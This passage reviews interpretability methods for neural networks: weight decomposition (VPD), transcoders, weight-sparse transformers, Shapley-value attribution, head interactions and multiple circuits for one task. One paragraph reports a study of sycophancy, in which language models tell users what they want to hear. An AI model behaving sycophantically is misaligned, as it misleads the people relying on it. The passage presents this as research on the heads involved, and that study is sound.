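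The six pieces are only part of the mechanism. When an adversary could restore any of the other pieces, fully or partly, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005, because the six pieces can produce "her" but can't suppress the routes that lead to other words. When the search required resistance to such attacks, it kept 150 pieces, and the probability under attack was 0.443. Bushnaq and colleagues believe that much earlier work on circuits has the same weakness, because it tests a circuit with everything else removed and not with parts of the rest restored.

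Several pieces in the third layer's MLP block respond to the first character of emoticons such as ":)". Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by changing what one of these pieces writes, so that it favours the letter "o" and the model produces surprised faces. For comparison, they trained small adjustments to the same matrix. An adjustment trained on 947 examples made the change with fewer side effects than the manual edit. One trained on 10 examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit in the surrounding text but more elsewhere. They call the example cherry-picked because they chose emoticons on the basis that the model seemed to have pieces devoted to them.

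### Comparison with methods based on activations

The researchers compared VPD with transcoders, which replace an MLP block with a wider layer trained to produce the same output from a few active features. For a given number of active units, VPD increased the model's loss less than the transcoders did, under all three ways they counted the units. But they had trained VPD to match the model's final predictions and the transcoders to match the output of each layer. When both had the same training objective, VPD's advantage disappeared. VPD still held up better when the researchers evaluated it differently from how they had trained it.

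VPD's pieces were about as easy to interpret as the transcoders' features. In one test, a language model had to pick out the one text that didn't activate a given unit from a set of texts that otherwise did. VPD scored similarly to the transcoders trained layer by layer, but only after the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

The clearest difference was in how the methods used extra capacity, which can lead to needless splitting of general features. Transcoders used nearly all the features they received, whether that was about 4,000 or 32,000. VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces at each of four sizes, the largest with eight times as many available as the smallest. (This count uses a different threshold from the figure of 10,000 above.)

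Removing pieces in every combination discourages such splitting. Suppose each of ten pieces writes the full "copy a digit" signal for its own digit and half the signal for the others. On an "8", the piece for 8 gives the right output by itself. But VPD also tests the model with some or all of the nine supposedly unimportant pieces switched on. With all nine on, the signal is 5.5 times as strong as it should be, so this division fails.

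### Cost, settings and uniqueness

Moving to smaller pieces solved APD's memory problem, but decomposition still takes a lot of compute. Judging by its published dimensions, the network that predicts importance in VPD has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model being decomposed. The decomposition also trained on about 13 billion tokens, a quarter as many as the model itself. Larger models will probably need a larger importance network and possibly more adversarial steps.

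The methods are also sensitive to their settings. APD found the right pieces in toy models only when its settings were within a very narrow range. Bushnaq and colleagues list six settings that usually need adjusting for a new model. If the penalty on importance is too high, the pieces no longer reproduce the model's behaviour, and if it is too low, too many are active at once. Researchers can compare the result with the known answer in a toy model, but they have to rely on indirect measures in a language model.

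Even a decomposition that scores well may not be the only one. Suppose $a_1$ and $a_2$ from the head at the start always occur together. The same matrix is also equal to

$$\tfrac12(a_1+a_2)\otimes(b_1+b_2) + \tfrac12(a_1-a_2)\otimes(b_1-b_2).$$

Both versions have two pieces. If the model needs both pieces on every text in either version, minimality gives no reason to choose one over the other. Grouping the two pieces into one component avoids an arbitrary choice, but the grouping has its own setting, which Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune carefully. The answer also depends on the texts, because minimality would be a reason to choose the original division if a new set included texts where $a_1$ occurs alone. VPD uses a stable number of pieces, which is encouraging, but two decompositions could have the same number of pieces and divide the weights differently.

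The definition of simplicity is also a choice. VPD favours pieces that the model rarely needs and that each read from one direction and write to one direction. Bushnaq and colleagues have no reason to believe this is the best measure of a computation's simplicity, and they don't yet have a general measure.

It is also unclear whether the method will work on much larger models. The decomposed model is about half the size of GPT-2 Small. The researchers were surprised by how many of its pieces help to close brackets, perhaps because this is one of the few tasks such a small model can do well. A larger model would have many more functions to separate, and more layers through which errors could spread.

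### Training models with fewer connections

Another option is to train a model whose functions are easier to separate from the start. In an ordinary transformer, each neuron connects to every dimension of the residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models in which most weights are exactly zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, which left each neuron with only a few connections.

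They then pruned sparse and ordinary ("dense") models to find the smallest circuit that could perform each of several simple tasks. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller on average. The models compared had similar pretraining loss, so the difference wasn't simply because the sparse models were worse at predicting text. Removing only a circuit's components severely damaged performance on its task, so they were necessary as well as sufficient. This doesn't show that the circuits are specific to their tasks.

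A sparse model has to be larger than a dense one to reach the same loss. Gao and colleagues found that larger models offer a better balance between capability and interpretability, but that models were hard to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

To study existing dense models, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models together with "bridges", linear maps that translate between the activations of a sparse model and a dense one. They trained the bridges so that a mixture of layers from both models could still predict text well. Researchers can then use the bridges to carry a change from one model to the other. But two layers can produce compatible activations by different computations, so a circuit in the sparse model is only a hypothesis about the dense one.

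A follow-up paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines the nonzero weights of sparse models one at a time. It reports that a substantial fraction of them can be explained individually, which is not true of the weights in dense models such as Pythia-70M. It also notes that a single weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. An explanation of a weight based on one set of texts may therefore leave out what it does on others.

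## Sharing credit among components that combine or substitute

Even if researchers could divide a model into pieces with one function each, several pieces might still produce a behaviour together. Removing them one at a time doesn't show how much each contributes, because the effect of a removal depends on what else is present.

Suppose a behaviour needs component C and either A or B, and the score is 1 when it works and 0 when it doesn't. Removing C lowers the score by 1, but removing just A or just B doesn't change it, because the other is still there. If each component's credit is the drop in score when it alone is removed, C gets 1 and A and B get 0, although losing both A and B is as bad as losing C. These credits also needn't add up to the full score of 1. They would add up to 0 if the behaviour needed only one of A and B, and to 2 if it needed both A and C.

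### Averaging over every order

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among its players, and it works equally well for components. Start with every component ablated and restore them one at a time. Each component gets credit for the change in score when it joins. Its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\Big[v\big(S_i(R)\cup\{i\}\big) - v\big(S_i(R)\big)\Big].$$

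Here $n$ is the number of components, $R$ runs over the $n!$ orders, $S_i(R)$ is the set of components that come before $i$ in order $R$, and $v(S)$ is the score when only the components in $S$ are intact. In the example there are six orders, and in each of them one component raises the score from 0 to 1:

| Order of restoring | Component that gets the credit |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | C |
| A, C, B | C |
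| B, A, C | C |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | B |

C therefore gets 4/6, or 2/3, and A and B get 1/6 each. The shares always add up to the difference between the intact score and the score with everything ablated. A component that never changes the score gets nothing, and two interchangeable components get equal shares.

A component's Shapley values for separate behaviours can also be added together, which is useful when it has several functions. Suppose a second behaviour needs only A. A earns 1/6 for the first behaviour and 1 for the second, so on the combined score of 2 it gets 7/6, while C gets 2/3 and B gets 1/6. It is better to keep the scores separate, because the total hides the fact that most of A's credit comes from one behaviour. *Can single knockouts accurately single out gene functions?* keeps them separate for genes, listing each gene's contribution to each task.

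### From lesions to image classifiers

*Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2004) introduced a method for calculating Shapley values from experiments that disable several elements at once. The paper applied the method to a model of the neurons that control swimming in lampreys and to experiments that cooled parts of cats' brains to shut them down temporarily.

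In *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005) used it on the worm *C. elegans*. Earlier researchers had destroyed combinations of eight pairs of sensory neurons with a laser and tested whether the worms could still find their way to an attractive chemical. Eight pairs allow 256 combinations, but there were data for only 31, so Kaufman and colleagues predicted the rest with a statistical model. One pair, ASE, contributed most for all four chemicals they analysed, while the importance of the others varied by chemical. Another pair, ASH, had a negative value, which means the worms did better on average without it. Other experiments had found that ASH helps worms avoid toxins, so it could hinder one behaviour while serving another.

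Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, found a larger conflict between Shapley values and single removals. They studied a small network that averaged 337 points in the arcade game Space Invaders, compared with 148 for random play. Removing neuron 0 made almost no difference. Yet cutting one of its 11 connections, a loop from the neuron back to itself, did more damage than cutting any other connection in the network. When they estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders, neuron 0 ranked first.

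They traced its importance to connections through which neurons inhibit themselves and each other. Without the loop, neuron 0 probably kept sending unrestrained signals, which could be worse than sending none. Similarly, for some pairs of neurons, removing one harmed the network's play, and removing the second as well restored it. Neurologists call this the Sprague effect, in which a second brain lesion partly or completely reverses the damage from the first.

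In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) applied the method to Inception-v3, a large image classifier. They calculated a value for each of its 17,216 filters, which each detect one pattern across the whole image, and removed filters by fixing their outputs at the average. Removing the 10 filters with the highest values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters did not change accuracy. This shows that the highest-ranked filters were important, but it doesn't test whether each filter's share was right.

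*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) applies the lesion version of the method to Mixtral-8x7B, a language model that sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks, called experts. It finds experts specific to particular languages.

### Cost, and the problem of damaged networks

The 144 heads of GPT-2 Small have about $2\times10^{43}$ possible combinations, too many to test. Researchers instead sample random orders and average each head's credit across them. In the example with A, B and C, A gets a credit of 1 in a sixth of the orders and 0 in the rest, so its value is about 0.17. An estimate from 100 random orders would typically be off by about 0.04, roughly a fifth of that value. Reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many orders.

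Ghorbani and Zou reduced the computation in two ways. They wanted only the 100 most important filters, so they stopped sampling a filter once it was clearly inside or outside that group. In a smaller network with 2,976 filters, this cut the samples needed from about 100,000 to fewer than 10,000 for most filters. They also stopped partway through each order, once they had removed enough filters for performance to fall below a threshold, and counted the remaining contributions as zero. This made the calculation almost ten times faster again.

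One weakness of the Shapley value is that it depends partly on how a component affects badly damaged networks. It averages the component's contribution over random orders of adding components. The component is equally likely to join at any point, so on average half of the others are missing when it does. In GPT-2 Small, that would mean about 71 missing heads. Such a network may hardly work, and its remaining components receive inputs unlike any they received in training. A component could get a high value by partly restoring that network's performance, even if it does little in the intact one.

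All of A's credit comes from the order C, A, B, in which B is missing when A joins. The value of 1/6 is therefore misleading if a researcher wants to know what would happen if A alone failed, since the effect would be 0. But reporting 0 would mislead a researcher who wants to know which components can support the behaviour. Researchers could average only over networks with a few components missing, but the shares might then not add up to the whole.

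### Redundancy and synergy

A single number per component can't show which components substitute for one another and which need one another. Kaufman and colleagues therefore also calculate an interaction term for each pair:

$$I_{AB} = \phi_{(AB)} - \phi_{A\,|\,\text{no }B} - \phi_{B\,|\,\text{no }A}.$$

The first term is the Shapley value of A and B treated as one component. The other two are the value of A when B is always absent and the value of B when A is always absent. In the example, A and B together share the credit equally with C, so the first term is 1/2. Without B, the behaviour needs both A and C, so A gets 1/2, and the same holds for B without A. The interaction is

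$$\tfrac12 - \tfrac12 - \tfrac12 = -\tfrac12.$$

The negative sign indicates redundancy, because A and B are worth less together than the sum of what each is worth without the other. For A and C, the interaction is $1 - 0 - \tfrac12 = +\tfrac12$, which indicates synergy. A negative interaction can also come from opposition. In the worms, the interaction between ASE and ASH was negative for three of the four chemicals because each pair of neurons suppressed the other's contribution.

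Most experiments on language models use a simpler comparison. They remove two components separately and then together. The direction of the result is easy to misread, because redundant components do *more* damage together than the sum of their separate effects:

| What the behaviour needs | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 (redundancy) |
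| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 (synergy) |
| Half the score from each | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |

The same components can interact in producing one behaviour but not another. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studied several kinds of sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. For one kind, the effect of removing ten attention heads together was 0.96 times the sum of their separate effects, so the effects nearly added up. For two other kinds, the effect of removing the same heads together was 1.27 to 1.48 times the sum.

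Part of this excess may come from measuring effects as KL divergences, which grow roughly with the square of a small change in the logits. If two heads each push the logits by the same small amount in the same direction, removing both causes about four times the divergence of removing one, which is twice the sum of their separate effects. Two heads whose effects on the logits simply add can therefore seem redundant.

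### Synergistic heads

In information theory, synergy instead means information that is available only from two sources together. If someone tosses two coins, seeing one gives no information about whether they match, but seeing both gives the answer. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, measured this synergy in models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. While a model generated 100 tokens, they recorded the length of each head's output vector at every token. They then estimated how much information each pair of heads carried redundantly and how much it carried only jointly, and ranked the heads from most synergistic to most redundant.

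Heads in the middle layers were mostly synergistic, while those in early and late layers were mostly redundant. This pattern was absent at the start of training and appeared gradually. Removing heads in order of synergy changed the models' output more than removing them in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads lowered accuracy on a mathematics test more than adding noise to random heads. Adding noise to the most redundant heads lowered accuracy the least.

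These experiments show that the ranking identifies important heads, but not that the heads combine in the sense of the interaction term. Showing that would require removing the heads both separately and together. The measure also ignores the content of a head's output, so it can't distinguish a head that outputs "Mary" from one that outputs "John" if their vectors have the same length. Because the synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, comparing them with heads drawn from the whole model can't separate the effect of synergy from the effect of depth. Random heads from the same layers would be a better control.

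### Communities of heads

Two other studies from 2026 grouped attention heads and then removed whole groups. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) grouped heads that focused their attention strongly on the same prompts. Such heads might be working together, or they might be responding to the same input without contributing anything jointly, so Xu compared removing each group with removing five random sets of the same size.

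In two ordinary models, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, removing the groups did more damage than removing the random sets. In OLMoE-1B-7B, a model with experts like Mixtral's, removing the group *improved* predictions. The positive results vary in strength. In one, removing five heads from OLMo's first layer raised the loss by 1.85, slightly more than the 1.78 from removing all 16 heads in that layer. But the intact model was right on only 1% of those prompts, so the test gives little evidence about which heads make the task possible.

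Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, grouped heads using only the weights, by scoring how closely the directions each head writes match those that later heads read. One group in GPT-2 Small contained 30 heads, including all five of the model's strongest induction heads. To test the group, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The second half is predictable only by copying from the first, so the drop in loss between the halves measures copying. Wang then replaced sets of heads with their average outputs:

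| Heads replaced | Share of copying lost |
|---|---|
| 5 induction heads | 60.8% |
| Previous token head 4.11 | 1.9% |
| The other 24 heads in the group | 13.5% |
| Head 4.11 and those 24 | 72.9% |
| All 30 heads | 94.7% |

Removing a random set of 30 heads from the same layers typically does only 1.9% damage. Removing the five induction heads and the other 25 heads separately does 133.7% damage in total, well over the 94.7% from removing all 30 together. This is the pattern for components that need one another, and it makes sense because induction heads rely on earlier heads for information about previous tokens. But within the 25, removing head 4.11 and the other 24 separately does only 15.4% damage in total, compared with 72.9% when they are removed together, so these heads seem to stand in for one another. The same group of heads therefore looks synergistic or redundant depending on how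 the researcher divides it.

The first result also depends on the scale. The joint loss can't be much more than 100%, so two large separate losses will often add up to more than the joint loss. If each removal instead took away a fixed fraction of the remaining copying, 39.2% would survive the first removal and 27.1% of that would survive the second, leaving 10.6%. Only 5.3% survived, so on this scale the two sets look slightly redundant. The redundancy between head 4.11 and the other 24 holds on both scales.

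The Shapley calculation for the two sets assigns 41.3 of the 94.7 points to the five induction heads and 53.4 to the other 25. These shares add up to the total, but they don't show the dependence between the sets.

The balance was different in GPT-2 Medium. Removing its five strongest induction heads caused a drop of only 4.7%, compared with 75.4% for removing the other 42 heads in their group and 93.4% for removing all 47. Some of the larger groups are harder to interpret. In Pythia-2.8B the group contained 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, so any random set from the same layers had to include many of the same heads.

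### Several circuits for one behaviour

If components can substitute for one another, different sets of them may produce the same behaviour. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for such sets. They described GPT-2 as a network of connections between heads, MLP blocks, the input and the output, and trained a switch for each connection. The training favoured circuits that had few connections, performed the task with all other connections set to zero, and stopped the model from performing it when removed. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

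For the John-and-Mary task, this gave circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each under 4% of the total. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of the distinct connections in the two circuits. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46. On eight other benchmark tasks, the overlap was 5% to 11%.

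However, the circuits found in 20 searches on the John-and-Mary task all shared 11 connections, out of 7,382 that appeared in at least one circuit. Random sets of the same size would almost certainly have shared none. With only those 11 connections, the model was right more than 90% of the time, and with just three of them, 86.7% of the time.

Those three connections form a chain from the input through the first MLP block to head 10.7 and then to the output. Head 10.7 is the copy suppression head, which in the intact model attends to "Mary" and lowers its score. In the three-connection circuit, its queries and keys receive no input, so it should attend equally to every word. "John" occurs twice, so the head would suppress it about twice as much as "Mary", and "Mary", the right answer, would score higher. If this explanation is correct, the circuit gets the right answer by a mechanism the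 intact model doesn't use.

Chen and colleagues also removed the three connections from the otherwise intact model. The score is the share of prompts on which the model preferred the right name:

| Connections removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

Each connection looks irrelevant when removed alone, but each has a Shapley value of about 23 points. These numbers fit a behaviour that needs any two of the three connections. That is strange for a chain, where cutting one link should already stop the signal. An accuracy of 31% also means that the model usually prefers the wrong name, so the loss of one path can't fully explain the results.

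Even the three connections together are not always necessary. They seem to be necessary for the whole task, since removing them from the circuits found earlier lowered average accuracy to 52.3%, and a new search from which Chen and colleagues barred them found no circuit above 80% accuracy. But when the researchers searched separately on prompts with each order of names, they found sparse circuits that worked without any of the three.

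### Why so many circuits work

Suppose 40 connections each add 0.25 logits to the right name. Together they make the model prefer the right name by 10 logits, but a lead of 1 logit would be enough. Any four connections then give the right answer, so the 40 can be divided into ten circuits that share no connections, even though the intact model uses all 40 and they don't interact. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that if connections contribute roughly additively and the right answer leads by some margin, a large network will contain many different sets of connections that add up to nearly the same result.

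A stricter test should therefore leave fewer circuits. In the imaginary model, a circuit that had to reproduce the full lead of 10 would need all 40 connections. Chen and colleagues found something similar with another search method. The lowest overlap between two circuits was 6.4% when they only had to rank the right name higher, and 34.0% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every word. Many of the alternatives may exist because the behaviour was loosely defined, but even the stricter test left more than one circuit.

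This undermines claims to have found *the* circuit for a behaviour. Finding a small set of connections that can perform a task shows one way parts of the model can perform it, but doesn't rule out others. This also calls into question benchmarks that grade a search method by whether it recovers one known circuit or by how small a circuit it finds.

Chen and colleagues consider the circuits "meaningful and causally relevant" and don't conclude that circuit research is mistaken. They see each circuit as one of many ways to perform the task, and they argue that the alternatives are active in the normal model rather than idle backups. Their tests support the claim of causal relevance, since removing either of the two John-and-Mary circuits reduced accuracy to about 46%, no better than guessing between two names.

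The same tests make it harder to regard the two circuits as independent. Removing the first leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections in place, yet the model fails. The 96 shared connections may be essential to both circuits, or the rest of the model may outweigh the effect of what remains of the second. The search may also have favoured shared connections, because it rewarded circuits whose removal ruined performance on the task. So the model's performance depends on each circuit as a whole, but might not depend on most of the connections in it.
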